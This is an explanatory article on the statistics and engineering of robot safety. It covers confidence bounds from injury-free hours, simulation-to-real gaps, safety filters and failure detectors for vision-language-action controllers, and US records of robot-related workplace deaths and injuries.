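The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

e^(−λT) = 0.05

λT = ln 20 ≈ 3

λ ≈ 3/T

If a robot operates for T hours without injuring anyone, the 95% upper confidence bound on its injury rate is about 3/T per hour, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 hours without an injury, the bound is 3 injuries per 1,000 hours. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone can't show that. The bound rises to about 4.7/T if one injury has happened and about 6.3/T if two have.

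The multiplication works only if injuries are independent, meaning that one doesn't make another more likely. A faulty update that reached a whole fleet overnight could cause several injuries on the same day. The injury rate also has to stay constant, which requires the same software and hardware to do the same work in the same conditions. Once a maker retrains the controller, the robot may behave differently from how it did in the earlier hours. Finally, somebody has to notice and record every injury.

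### What 65,000 hours could show

Agility's humanoid Digit has logged more than 65,000 operating hours, according to Claims Journal. If nobody was injured in that time, the upper bound on the injury rate is 3/65,000, or about 4.6 injuries per 100,000 hours.

For comparison, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Warehousing and Storage* page gives 4.5 recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time warehouse workers in 2025. Injuries alone come to 4.4, according to the bureau's *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026). The bureau treats 100 full-time workers as 200,000 hours of work, so the rate of 4.5 equals 2.25 cases per 100,000 hours.

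The upper bound on Digit's injury rate is about twice the warehouse rate. A robot that injured people at the warehouse rate would have a 23 per cent chance of operating for 65,000 hours without injuring anyone. Ruling out that rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about 133,000 hours without an injury.

The warehouse injury rate is a lenient target because it covers all injuries to warehouse workers, including those from lifting and slipping. A robot that matched it would double the risk for someone who always worked beside it. To show that the robot added no more than 1 per cent to that person's risk, the maker would need about 13 million hours of operation without an injury. But a robot that takes over heavy lifting may also prevent some injuries, so an employer comparing the whole warehouse before and after might reasonably accept a larger added risk from the robot itself.

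A much bigger problem is that Digit worked behind barriers, so the rule's assumption of unchanged conditions fails once the barriers are removed. Even on the generous assumption that people were within reach for 1 per cent of the time, there would be 650 contact hours, and the bound would be 4.6 injuries per 1,000 contact hours. At that rate, someone who worked beside the robot full time would have about nine injuries a year.

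### Trials in the laboratory

Researchers usually count trials instead of hours. If a robot fails each trial with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives an upper bound on p of about 3/n, as before. A robot that succeeds in all 100 trials could still have a failure rate of 3 per cent, which would mean dropping about 15 items in a shift of 500.

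Robot studies usually use 20 to 40 trials, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025). According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, a robot's failure rate could still be as high as 13.9 per cent after 20 trials without a failure, and 5.8 per cent after 50.

Measured success rates near 50 per cent are even less precise. *RoboLab* (2026) puts the uncertainty at about 30 percentage points either way after 10 trials and about 10 points after 100. Comparing two controllers is harder still. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a case in which two controllers had 20 trials each and their success rates differed by 18 points, but the one with the lower rate still had more than a one-in-ten chance of being better. Testers can save some effort by checking results as they arrive and stopping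 once the answer is clear. *Physical AI* reports savings of up to 32 per cent from one such method.

*Sample, Simulate, Select* (Memmesheimer and Behnke, 2026) reports one of the better records without a failure. A Unitree G1 humanoid performed 177 different movements generated from written descriptions and finished every one standing. By the formula above, it could still fail to do so as often as 1.7 per cent of the time, or about once in 60 movements. That bound applies only to movements like the ones Memmesheimer and Behnke chose. They had first tried each movement in simulation and excluded any in which the robot fell, moved a joint too fast or lowered its hips below half a metre. On the real robot, they ran every movement first with a gantry ready to catch it, and repeated only some without the gantry.

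Trials may not be independent either. In a long factory run, for example, a part that the robot leaves crooked can spoil the next job. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated factory tasks, therefore recommends counting each run as one trial or allowing for the links between jobs. If 100 successful jobs came from five runs of 20, and the jobs in a run always succeeded or failed together, the researchers would have only five independent results, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be 45 per cent.

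### Deaths, and the calculation for driverless cars

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so measuring them through operating experience takes much longer. The latest official US rate, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fatal work injuries down in 2024* (2026), is 3.3 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers. At 2,000 hours per worker, that is 3.3 deaths in 200 million hours. Showing that a robot kills people no more often than this would take about 180 million hours without a death. A fleet of 10,000 robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, would need nine years to collect those hours, but only two working days to collect the 133,000 hours for the injury comparison.

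The national death rate includes dangerous trades such as construction. Warehousing had 32 deaths in 2024 and employs about 1.84 million people, which suggests a rate of roughly 1.7 deaths per 100,000 workers. The fleet would have to operate for about 17 years without a death to show that it matches that rate.

A shorter record can still rule out a much higher death rate. The fleet would reach 1.8 million hours in about a month, and if no one had died by then, a death rate 100 times the national one would be implausible.

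A widely cited version of this argument concerns driverless cars. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research organisation RAND, asked how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Their formula for a clean record, a standard one for testing how long products last, is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

where n is the number of miles, C is the confidence level and R is the chance of getting through one mile without the event in question. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. With C at 95 per cent, the formula gives 275 million miles, the same answer as the rule of three.

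They also asked two harder questions, because a real fleet will eventually have a fatal crash:

| What the miles would show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20 per cent lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

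The second row is so much larger because estimating a rate to within 20 per cent takes about 96 events, and at one death per 92 million miles, 96 deaths correspond to about 8.8 billion miles. The mileage in the third row gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. A larger fleet would cover the same miles in less time. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years for the 275 million miles and about 500 years for the 11 billion.

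Young (2020) concluded more optimistically, in *Automated Driving System Safety*, that "only millions" of miles are typically needed to validate a fatal-crash target. The figure for Sweden was 1.9 billion miles because fatal crashes are so rare there. But a few million miles without a death can't show that a car is as safe as American drivers, because a fleet with their death rate would have no deaths in 5 million miles about 95 per cent of the time.

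Kalra and Paddock concluded that only crash rates seemed practical to compare by test driving, and that developers would also need other methods. They expected some uncertainty to remain even with those methods.

### Simulation

A computer can run thousands of simulated robots at once without endangering anyone. Using their operating hours as evidence that a real robot is safe assumes that the simulated robots fail in the same situations as the real one, and about as often.

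*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared how simulation and reality ranked five vision-language-action models on nine tabletop tasks, using three simulators and a real arm. The comparison used 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones, with variations in the lighting, the layout, the wording of the instruction and the objects. The average rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM.

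Briefly training the models on examples from REALM raised its correlation to 0.875. But with 20 examples per task instead of 10, REALM was worse at showing which changes harmed performance most than it had been without any training. The real ranking is itself rather uncertain, since each model had only five real runs per task and type of change.

A safety claim needs an accurate rate, and a simulator can rank models correctly while getting their rates wrong. In *SimFoundry* (2026), simulated and real results agreed well on which models were better at stacking dishes, but the model π0 succeeded in all of its real trials and only 34 per cent of its simulated ones. This simulator underestimated the model's success rate, which is the safer kind of error, but another could just as easily overestimate it.

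Badithela and colleagues correct for such errors with a method called SureSim. Testers run the robot in many simulated scenes and repeat a random sample of them in reality. They take the average simulated score and add the average difference between the real and simulated scores in the repeated scenes. If the simulated average is 90 per cent and the real robot scores an average of 8 points lower than the simulated one in the repeated scenes, the estimate is 82 per cent.

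In tests on a robot arm picking up toy kitchen items, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by 20 to 25 per cent when real and simulated scores were reasonably well correlated, but did not reduce it when the correlation was close to zero.

That saving is useful in a laboratory, but evidence about deaths falls short by a factor of thousands. The correction also depends on the real trials, so the rule of three still applies. Suppose a million simulated hours and 1,000 matching real hours all pass without an injury. The simulator may still lack some hazard, such as a wet patch on the floor, and only the real hours provide evidence about it. Those hours can only put an upper bound of 3 per 1,000 hours on the rate of such injuries, however long the simulation runs.

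How much a simulator's missing details matter depends on what is being tested. Participants in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several driverless-car companies, said that a simulator can be adequate for testing how a car plans its route but unsuitable for testing what it detects. Lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour are expensive or difficult to reproduce.

### Searching for rare failures

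Testers can also look for rare failures instead of waiting for them. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026) does this with a small wheeled rover that steers by camera. The program added patches of noise to the camera images, concentrating on the parts that most influenced the steering. It kept the patches that changed the steering most with the fewest altered pixels, then modified them and tried again.

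When a selection of the patches was tried on the real rover, about 95 per cent of the failures predicted by simulation also occurred, but simulation had predicted only 67 per cent of the real failures. There is therefore good reason to fix whatever fails in simulation, but passing there is much weaker evidence of safety.

*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) found a similar gap with small drones. Four of six faults found in simulation also appeared in field tests. The other two involved failsafe behaviour and the geofence, which keeps a drone inside a permitted area, so the simulator was wrong about a safety feature in both cases.

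Search is especially useful for situations that are too dangerous to stage. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) used Google's video-generation model Veo to predict what a robot would do in artificially edited scenes. In one, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and Veo predicted that its gripper would touch a person's hand. When the researchers rebuilt the scenes with props, the real robot showed the unsafe behaviour too.

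To turn a list of failures into an injury rate, testers need to know how often each dangerous situation arises. Suppose that a child runs in front of a delivery robot once every 10,000 hours, and the robot hits a child-sized dummy in 2 of 100 staged trials. The estimate is then 2 collisions per million hours. The trials take perhaps a day, far less time than it would take to observe enough collisions in normal operation, but the estimate assumes that the 10,000-hour figure is right, that the dummy is a good substitute for a child, and that nobody has overlooked a worse situation. Badithela and colleagues, writing about driverless cars, warn that real surroundings are hard to model and that modeling errors can bias the result.

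### Counting near misses and minor accidents

Minor events happen more often than deaths, so a fleet collects useful numbers of them sooner. In a mailing-list reply to the RAND figures, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes. About a million miles would be enough, which 100 cars could cover in a year by driving 10,000 miles each. Bishop reasoned that seat belts and airbags stop many crashes from becoming fatal, and that driverless cars will have them too.

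This assumes that the proportion of crashes that kill somebody stays about the same. If the software were very good at avoiding bumps in car parks but no better than people at avoiding pedestrians at speed, the crash rate would fall much further than the death rate.

Falls are the obvious event to count for humanoids, but counting them strengthens a safety claim only if separate evidence, such as crash-dummy tests, shows how often a fall injures somebody. Suppose a fleet working near people has 300 falls in 300,000 hours and none injures anyone. That is one fall per 1,000 hours, and by the rule of three at most 1 per cent of falls cause an injury. Multiplying the two gives a bound of 1 injury per 100,000 hours. Applying the rule directly to the 300,000 injury-free hours gives the same bound.

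Counting falls is still worth doing because, if an update doubled the number of falls, the maker would notice long before it could detect a change in injuries.

### Pooling a fleet's hours

Every fleet calculation above adds up the hours of many robots, which is the simplest way to reach a large total. This assumes that the robots are similar enough to treat as the same machine, and that they run the same software in similar conditions.

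Frequent software updates make this requirement hard to meet. If the fleet of 10,000 received new software every month, each version would run for about 1.7 million hours, which is plenty for the comparison with warehouse injuries but about a hundredth of what the comparison with deaths requires. Many updates change very little, so restarting the count after every one is probably too strict, but it is difficult to know which updates to a learned controller are minor. In the household tests described earlier, even extra training on harmless demonstrations made one model cause harm more often.

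Pooling can also hide a dangerous use among many safe ones. Suppose a fleet works a million hours without an injury, 99 per cent of them in fenced cells and the rest in shops. The upper bound for the whole fleet is 3 injuries per million hours. A shopkeeper would need the bound for the 10,000 hours in shops, which is 3 injuries per 10,000 hours, a hundred times higher.

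## What can be added to a learned controller to keep it safe?

An engineer who can't verify a learned controller can still limit what it does. A much simpler component checks each action the controller outputs before it reaches the motors, and passes it on, changes it or replaces it. Engineers can test this component thoroughly and sometimes prove it correct, as with the small speed limiter described earlier. The robot should stay within its limits however badly the learned controller behaves. The hard part is giving the simple component correct information about the surroundings and a safe action to substitute.

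### Switching to a fallback

The simplex architecture, a design from the 1990s, has a main controller, a fallback controller and a switching rule. The main controller runs the robot in normal operation and can be arbitrarily complex. The fallback does so little that engineers can verify it. For example, it might only brake in a straight line. The switching rule hands over control before it is too late for the fallback to prevent an accident.

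Suppose a wheeled robot drives towards a shelf at 1.5 metres a second and can brake at 1.5 metres per second squared. It needs 1.5² ÷ (2 × 1.5) = 0.75 metres to stop. If the switching rule runs every tenth of a second, the robot can travel another 15 centimetres between checks, so the rule has to switch to the fallback when the shelf is still 0.9 metres away. If it switches at 0.7 metres, the robot will hit the shelf even if the fallback brakes as hard as it can.

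A fallback controller suits wheeled robots and fixed arms, which can simply stop. For a legged robot, the fallback may have to be nearly as complicated as the main controller, and so nearly as hard to verify.

### Limiting the speed of approach

A switching rule takes over completely or not at all. A control barrier function corrects the action only as much as necessary. It is a formula, h, that is positive when the robot is safely inside a limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, give the condition that every action must meet:

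ḣ ≥ −α(h)

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is a function that is zero when h is zero and rises with h. The robot may therefore approach the limit quickly from far away, but the speed at which it may approach falls to zero at the limit.

Take a robot that drives straight towards a person who is standing still and must stay at least 0.5 metres away. If d is the distance between them, then h = d − 0.5. If the robot approaches at speed v, then ḣ = −v. With α(h) = 1 × h, a gain of 1 per second, the condition becomes

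v ≤ d − 0.5

The robot may therefore approach at up to 1.5 metres a second when it is 2 metres away, and at up to 0.5 metres a second at 1 metre. At half a metre it has to stop. If the learned controller outputs a speed of 0.3 metres a second at a distance of 1 metre, the filter changes nothing. If it outputs 0.8, the filter cuts the speed to 0.5.

Even at the highest permitted speed, the robot never crosses the limit, because h shrinks by the same proportion every second. Starting from 2 metres, the robot would be 1.05 metres away after one second and 0.70 metres after two.

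The proof assumes that the robot can slow down as fast as the formula requires. With a gain of 1, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second has to brake at 1.5 metres per second squared. A gain of 3 would let it keep that speed until it was 1 metre away, but it would then have to brake three times as hard, which a heavy robot might not manage.

A moving person makes the condition much harder to meet. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second, the robot has to start backing away when they are 2 metres apart, and at 1 metre it has to retreat at 1.1 metres a second. If there is a wall behind the robot, no action satisfies the condition. Designers can settle for a weaker guarantee, such as that the robot will stop before anyone touches it.

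### A correct filter with a wrong reading

Now suppose that the person is 0.6 metres away but the sensor reads 1 metre. The filter allows 0.5 metres a second, when it should allow only 0.1. If the error stays the same, the robot crosses the half-metre limit after about 0.2 seconds and comes to rest about 10 centimetres from the person. The filter has worked as designed and the proof about it is still valid, but the proof applies only to the measured distance.

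If engineers know that a distance sensor's error never exceeds 0.4 metres, they can subtract 0.4 metres from every reading. A robot set to stop 0.5 metres from an obstacle will then stop when the sensor reads 0.9 metres, even if the reading is right, so it may be unable to get down a narrow aisle. The margin doesn't help if the sensor fails to detect a person at all.

### A barrier around a VLA's movements

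Hu and colleagues built a barrier filter called AEGIS for VLAs. It works without retraining the VLA:

1. A vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image, and names the one object most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton.
2. Another network finds that object in the image. Depth measurements convert it into a cloud of points, and the software fits an ellipsoid around them. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper.
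3. At each step, 20 times a second, a solver finds the action closest to the VLA's own that still satisfies the barrier condition.

The filter takes about 0.36 milliseconds per step, a small fraction of the time the VLA needs. Its gain is 10 per second, so a gripper moving at 0.2 metres a second starts to slow down only 2 centimetres from the obstacle. That distance may be enough for a milk carton, but it is very little for a person's hand, which can move.

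To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues created SafeLIBERO, a set of 32 simulated scenes with obstacles close to the target or in the arm's path. They ran the VLA π0.5 50 times in each scene, with and without the filter. These are the results in per cent:

| Tasks | No collision, π0.5 alone | No collision, with AEGIS | Task success, π0.5 alone | Task success, with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0 | 68.0 | 59.3 | 68.5 |
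| Goal | 20.0 | 76.5 | 60.0 | 82.8 |
| Object | 18.0 | 71.3 | 57.5 | 72.5 |
| Long | 16.5 | 59.8 | 54.3 | 46.3 |
| Average | 17.1 | 68.9 | 57.8 | 67.5 |

On average, the filter improved both safety and task success, because an arm that knocks things over often makes its task impossible. The long tasks are the exception. Hu and colleagues note that avoiding an obstacle can push the arm into positions that were rare in the VLA's training, where it may behave erratically and never return to the task.

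Hu and colleagues also prove that the gripper can't touch the obstacle, provided that perception is accurate and the ellipsoids fully enclose both objects. The arm still hit something in 31 per cent of the trials. They mainly blame the perception software, which picked the wrong obstacle, put it in the wrong place or made it too small. To remove stray measurements, the software discards the 20 per cent of points farthest from the centre of the cloud, which can also remove real parts of the obstacle. The proof covers only the gripper, so other parts of the arm, such as the elbow, can still hit things. Hu and colleagues also tried AEGIS on a real arm in two tasks, but they present those results as videos, without collision rates.

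Later filters do better. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) applies the barrier condition while the VLA is generating its plan, instead of correcting one finished action at a time. The method completes 81.62 per cent of SafeLIBERO tasks and avoids collisions in 82.81 per cent of trials, which still leaves a collision in about one in six. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) tracks moving obstacles continuously and reports over 43 per cent fewer collisions in changing scenes than a method that analyses the scene only once. This may be the more useful improvement for work near people, because they move around.

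### Training a VLA to cause less harm

A maker can also change the VLA itself. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained a mobile robot by trial and error in simulated homes, where it had to find objects, pick them up or fetch them from other rooms. Each violation added 1 to a safety cost. Violations included repeated collisions in tight corners, damage to fragile objects near the target, and touching dangerous equipment such as a stovetop that was on. In simplified form, training maximises

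task reward − λ × safety cost

The weight λ rises when the average cost is above a chosen limit and falls when the cost is below it. This worked better than any fixed weight, because a low weight allows too many violations and a high weight makes the robot too cautious to finish its tasks. Zhang and colleagues set the limit at a fifth of the cost of FLaRe, a similar method that trains only for task success.

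| Task | Safety cost per run, FLaRe | Safety cost per run, SafeVLA | Task success, FLaRe | Task success, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 12.4 | 1.9 | 82.2% | 86.5% |
| Pick it up | 7.1 | 0.4 | 91.2% | 92.8% |
| Fetch it | 43.4 | 8.1 | 60.5% | 63.7% |

Across the three tasks, the cost fell by 83.58 per cent with no loss of success. When Zhang and colleagues gave the robot unfamiliar tasks, it nearly always failed but still behaved fairly safely. Its average cost was 2.2 per run, compared with 71.7 for FLaRe. A household robot will often fail, so it matters a lot that it fails harmlessly.

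However, the training limits only the average cost. A limit of one violation per run would allow a robot to commit none in 99 runs and 100 in the next. The controller is also less safe in unfamiliar surroundings. When Zhang and colleagues changed the colours in the fetching scenes, the cost rose to 15.3. They published videos of a real robot using the trained controller to avoid obstacles in a picking task, but all their figures come from simulation.

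Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, try to avoid the trade-off between reward and cost. They train a second network, a safety critic, to estimate

V(s) = max over controllers of the lowest future safety margin, starting from s

If V is negative, even the best possible controller starting from situation s would eventually break a limit. The full formula also gives less weight to the distant future. The VLA trains only for task success while the critic rates the situation as recoverable, and only to get back to safety otherwise. The safety margins come from a vision-language model that scores each camera image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is.

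In five simulated environments, ShieldVLA's safety cost was 21 to 74 per cent lower than SafeVLA's, and Tayal and Nambi report an average reduction of 57 per cent. They count a run as successful only if the robot reaches the goal without any violations. By that measure, SafeVLA succeeded in 34 per cent of the fetching runs and ShieldVLA in 49 per cent. ShieldVLA's success rate ranged from 32 to 68 per cent across the environments, so it still often failed to reach the goal or broke a limit.

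The same comparison includes an older barrier filter that works from camera images. In the navigation task, it had a slightly lower safety cost than ShieldVLA (1.22 against 1.44), but it succeeded in 24 per cent of runs, compared with 68 per cent for ShieldVLA. Operators may soon switch off a filter that makes a robot this much less useful.

### Detecting that a task is going wrong

Another kind of runtime monitor looks for signs that the VLA is failing. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network to compute a failure score from the numbers inside a VLA while the robot works. These numbers tend to be similar whenever a VLA is failing, even in different tasks, so the network partly works on tasks it wasn't trained on. If the score passes a threshold, the robot can stop, back up or ask for help.

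The threshold comes from a statistical method called conformal prediction. Testers record the scores from successful runs and calculate a threshold that, say, 90 per cent of such runs should never exceed. If later runs resemble the recorded ones, at most about 10 per cent of successful runs will cause a false alarm. The guarantee does not limit missed failures, which matter more for safety.

In simulations of tasks new to it, the detector scored a failed run higher than a successful one about 78 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. *SAFE* also tests the detector on a real arm, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each of 13 tasks, where the detector did better than the alternatives. Conditions may change after testers set the threshold, for example if someone moves a camera. *SAFECAST* (2026) addresses this by training and calibrating detectors on deliberately altered scenes.

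*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) presents a failure detector that needs no recordings of failures, which can be expensive and dangerous to collect. One part measures how far the VLA's internal numbers are from those it produces on its training data. The other compares successive plans, which usually overlap because the VLA plans further ahead than the robot moves before the next plan. Persistent disagreement between overlapping plans is a sign of trouble. Seligmann and colleagues tested the detector on six real tasks, with about 80 runs for each controller. On a score that combines missed failures and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, it reached 1.00 for the model X-VLA in a kitchen task but only 0.63 for π0.5 in a task with cups.

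The right response to a failure depends on its type, since a robot that has dropped a cup can try again but one that has trapped somebody's hand should not. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tests a method for identifying the type of failure. On a real robot, the method was right 54 to 57 per cent of the time in familiar tasks. In unfamiliar ones it was right 13 to 22 per cent of the time, about as often as guessing.

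These detectors look for task failure, which isn't the same as danger. A robot that closes a microwave door on a cat, as in the household tests described earlier, has completed its task, so a detector trained on failed tasks would probably not raise an alarm.

### Checking actions before the robot moves

*Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) checks each sequence of five movements before the robot carries it out. A learned checker uses the images, the instruction, the robot's position and the planned movements to estimate whether the sequence is good enough. If it isn't, the VLA generates another, up to five sequences in total.

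In simulated LIBERO tasks, this raised a fairly weak VLA's average success rate from 30.79 to 37.62 per cent. Picking one of several sequences at random didn't help, so the improvement came from the checker. In a separate test, the checker let through 2 per cent of the invalid sequences and rejected about 5 per cent of the valid ones. "Invalid" mostly means unlikely to help complete the task, with extra penalties for events such as collisions and dropped objects.

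The checks and repeated attempts increased the average time per step from 0.61 to 1.10 seconds. A person can walk about 1.8 metres in 1.10 seconds, so the scene may no longer match the images that the checker approved.

Pre-VLA makes a robot more competent, but it is not a safety function in its present form. It checks nothing in the first 20 steps of a task. A safety function would stop the robot if all five sequences failed the check, but Pre-VLA has the robot carry out the one with the best score. Sun and colleagues made this choice so that the robot wouldn't get stuck, which is reasonable if the aim is a higher success rate.

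### When the safety function is itself learned

A traditional safety scanner measures distance with a laser and uses no learned software. But it can't tell a person from a pallet, so the robot has to slow down for both. A camera with a learned person detector could let the robot keep working near pallets and stop only for people. Agility plans to use AI software to detect people around Digit 5.

A detector can miss someone even when every component is working. If people approach a robot 20 times an hour and the detector misses one person in 10,000, there is a dangerous failure every 500 hours on average, or 2 × 10⁻³ per hour. That is 2,000 times the upper limit for performance level d. To get below that limit, the detector would have to miss fewer than one person in 20 million. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take about 60 million encounters without a miss.

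Taking many pictures of the same person helps less than one might expect, because a detector that misses someone crouching behind a trolley in a dark coat in one image will probably miss them in the next. A detector can also become less accurate after installation as the lens gets dirty, the lighting changes or workers get new uniforms. It may give no sign of this, whereas a broken wire in a light curtain triggers a stop.

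NVIDIA offers a design meant to catch some of these problems. Cameras around a warehouse feed learned software that detects and tracks people and vehicles. A separate monitor checks the images for blocked cameras, lost connections and conditions unlike those in the training data, such as dimmed lights. A simple program with a fixed set of states, running on an isolated part of the chip, makes the final decision. If the monitor reports a problem, that program stops relying on the cameras and goes back to the robot's own safety sensors. This is close to the simplex design, in which a learned system does the difficult work and a simpler one serves as a fallback.

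But the cameras can also switch protection off. In NVIDIA's example, a driverless forklift loads a trailer, and its own sensors keep registering the walls and cargo as obstacles. The system mutes the forklift's safety sensors when the cameras detect nobody in the loading area, so that the forklift can work at full speed, and reactivates them when somebody walks in. The testing company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the safety concept. NVIDIA says the result is more reliable protection than the forklift's own sensors can provide, but it gives no rate of missed detections. If the cameras miss a worker while the forklift's sensors are muted, neither system protects that worker. The monitor may not help, because one person in an unusual position can be hard to detect in an otherwise ordinary image.

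Without muting, two detectors are safer than one, because the robot stops if either detects a person. How much safer depends on whether they make the same mistakes:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A has missed)

If two detectors each miss one person in 1,000 and their errors are unrelated, both miss the same person only once in a million encounters. If the second detector misses a tenth of the people the first one misses, both fail once in 10,000 encounters, a hundred times as often. Two cameras with networks trained on the same images are likely to share many errors. A camera and a laser scanner should share fewer, because darkness doesn't affect the scanner. They can still share a blind spot, such as the area under the raised forks of the forklift that killed a dock coordinator in 2015.

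### Keeping plastic out of the oven

Simple safety layers work well for distance, speed and force. Sensors can measure all three directly, an engineer can write each limit as a number, and the check is fast enough to run at every step. For a fixed arm or a wheeled robot with good sensors, these layers nearly close the gap between what a learned controller might do and what an engineer can vouch for. Most of the remaining collisions in the AEGIS tests came from errors in how the cameras and software located obstacles, which better sensors can reduce.

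Safety filters are less effective at keeping a robot balanced. A filter can block a command that would make a humanoid lean too far, but it can't prevent a passing trolley from pushing the robot over.

These additions do least for a rule such as "don't put plastic in a hot oven". A barrier could keep the gripper out of the oven, but then the robot couldn't cook with it. The rule depends on what the object is made of and whether the oven is on. The logic takes one line of code that anyone can verify, but a learned model has to supply those facts, so the check is only as good as that model's ability to recognise plastic. Safety training can cover such hazards, and Zhang and colleagues used it for stovetops, but it only makes violations rarer.

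A more promising approach is to have a large model judge whether a job is risky before the robot starts, and have a separate program block the movement if the model says it is. In the household tests by Chang and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna recognised nearly all the dangers when asked but often caused harm anyway, so blocking the jobs it called risky might have prevented much of that harm. But it would still have missed about one dangerous scene in 23, and we can't tell from those questions how many harmless chores it would have blocked.

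A large model is also slow. Li and colleagues warn that where milliseconds matter, a correct safety decision can arrive too late. Grover and colleagues explain that a VLA with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes of memory, which can be more than a robot's computer has available. They favour separating fast control from slower reasoning. For safety, this would mean running a barrier filter on its own processor to protect people's hands and leaving the oven question to a large model, which can take several seconds because the delay is harmless. The model's answer can become outdated, though, if a child opens the oven door after the model has approved the job.

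Stopping may not be the right response to this kind of danger either. If an arm freezes while holding a plastic bowl inside a hot oven, the bowl will melt. The robot needs somewhere safe to put the bowl, and the learned controller may be the only part of the system that can move it there.

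## How often do robots injure workers?

Each year, US records contain one or two robot-related deaths and about ten accidents in which a robot seriously injures someone. The true numbers are probably higher, but nobody knows by how much. Injury records have had no separate code for robots, so researchers have to search short written descriptions for words such as "robot". Robots also prevent injuries by taking over dangerous work, and in factories they have probably prevented far more than they have caused. In warehouses, severe injuries seem to have fallen while minor ones rose.

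### Deaths

In *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) counted 41 deaths over those 26 years. The data came from the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the states compile from death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and other documents. Layne, a NIOSH researcher, searched the census's descriptions for terms such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each match to check that a robot had played a part.

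Stationary robots were involved in 34 of the deaths (83 per cent) and mobile ones in seven. In 32 cases, the robot hit the worker while moving under its own power. At least 24 deaths happened during maintenance, often while someone was freeing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Robots spend only a small part of their time under repair, so an hour of maintenance is probably far more dangerous than an hour of normal operation.

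Deaths barely increased over the period, with 19 in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13. In 2017, NIOSH's director of safety research, Dawn Castillo, predicted that deaths would rise as companies bought more robots and new types arrived, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017). Annual installations worldwide had already grown about eightfold since 1993, so the risk per robot had probably fallen.

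The numbers are too small to show much more than that. Nine deaths in the count's last five years are compatible with a long-run average of about four to 17 per five years. The count also stops in 2017, before most of today's mobile robots and all commercial humanoids. Deaths have continued since. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "robot" include a February 2024 case in which a robot arm crushed a worker's chest.

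### Why NIOSH's count fell from 61 to 41

In 2017 NIOSH announced a higher count than Layne's for a shorter period, 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015. Cheng (2019), in *Robotics Research and Applications for Occupational Safety and Health*, describes the 61 as the result of a keyword search of the same census Layne used, so a different source doesn't explain the discrepancy. Cheng's slide calls all 61 deaths "traditional" robot deaths, meaning the robots were fixed in place or caged, while Layne's smaller total includes mobile robots, so a broader definition doesn't seem to explain it either. Carr (2023), in *Robotics research in other industries*, presents a nearly identical NIOSH slide with 41 in place of 61 and cites Layne, who doesn't mention the earlier figure.

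The most likely explanation is that Layne's manual check removed false matches. Layne rejected cases whose description mentioned a robot only as part of the dead worker's usual job. OSHA's keyword search results include a clear false match, a 2023 entry headed "Employee Dies Of Natural Causes".

If three or four of Layne's 41 deaths happened in 2016 and 2017, the check would have had to remove about 23 of the original 61, or nearly 40 per cent. That is plausible, because researchers in Ohio later rejected 55 per cent of the keyword matches they checked in injury claims. But this explanation isn't certain, because the two NIOSH searches may also have used different keywords.

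The count of 41 deaths could still be too low. Layne believes the search probably missed some deaths and suggests searching for terms such as "manipulator" might have found more. Any such search would still miss deaths whose descriptions mention only a "machine".

### Severe injuries

Since 2015, US employers have had to tell OSHA within 24 hours about any work accident that leads to inpatient hospitalization, an amputation or the loss of an eye. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot-related accidents in these reports for 2015 to 2022.

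Of the accidents, 54 involved stationary robots and led to 66 injuries, most often a lost finger or a broken bone in the head or torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and led to 27 injuries, mostly broken bones in the legs and feet. The difference makes sense, since a robot arm grips things at bench height and a wheeled robot drives along the floor.

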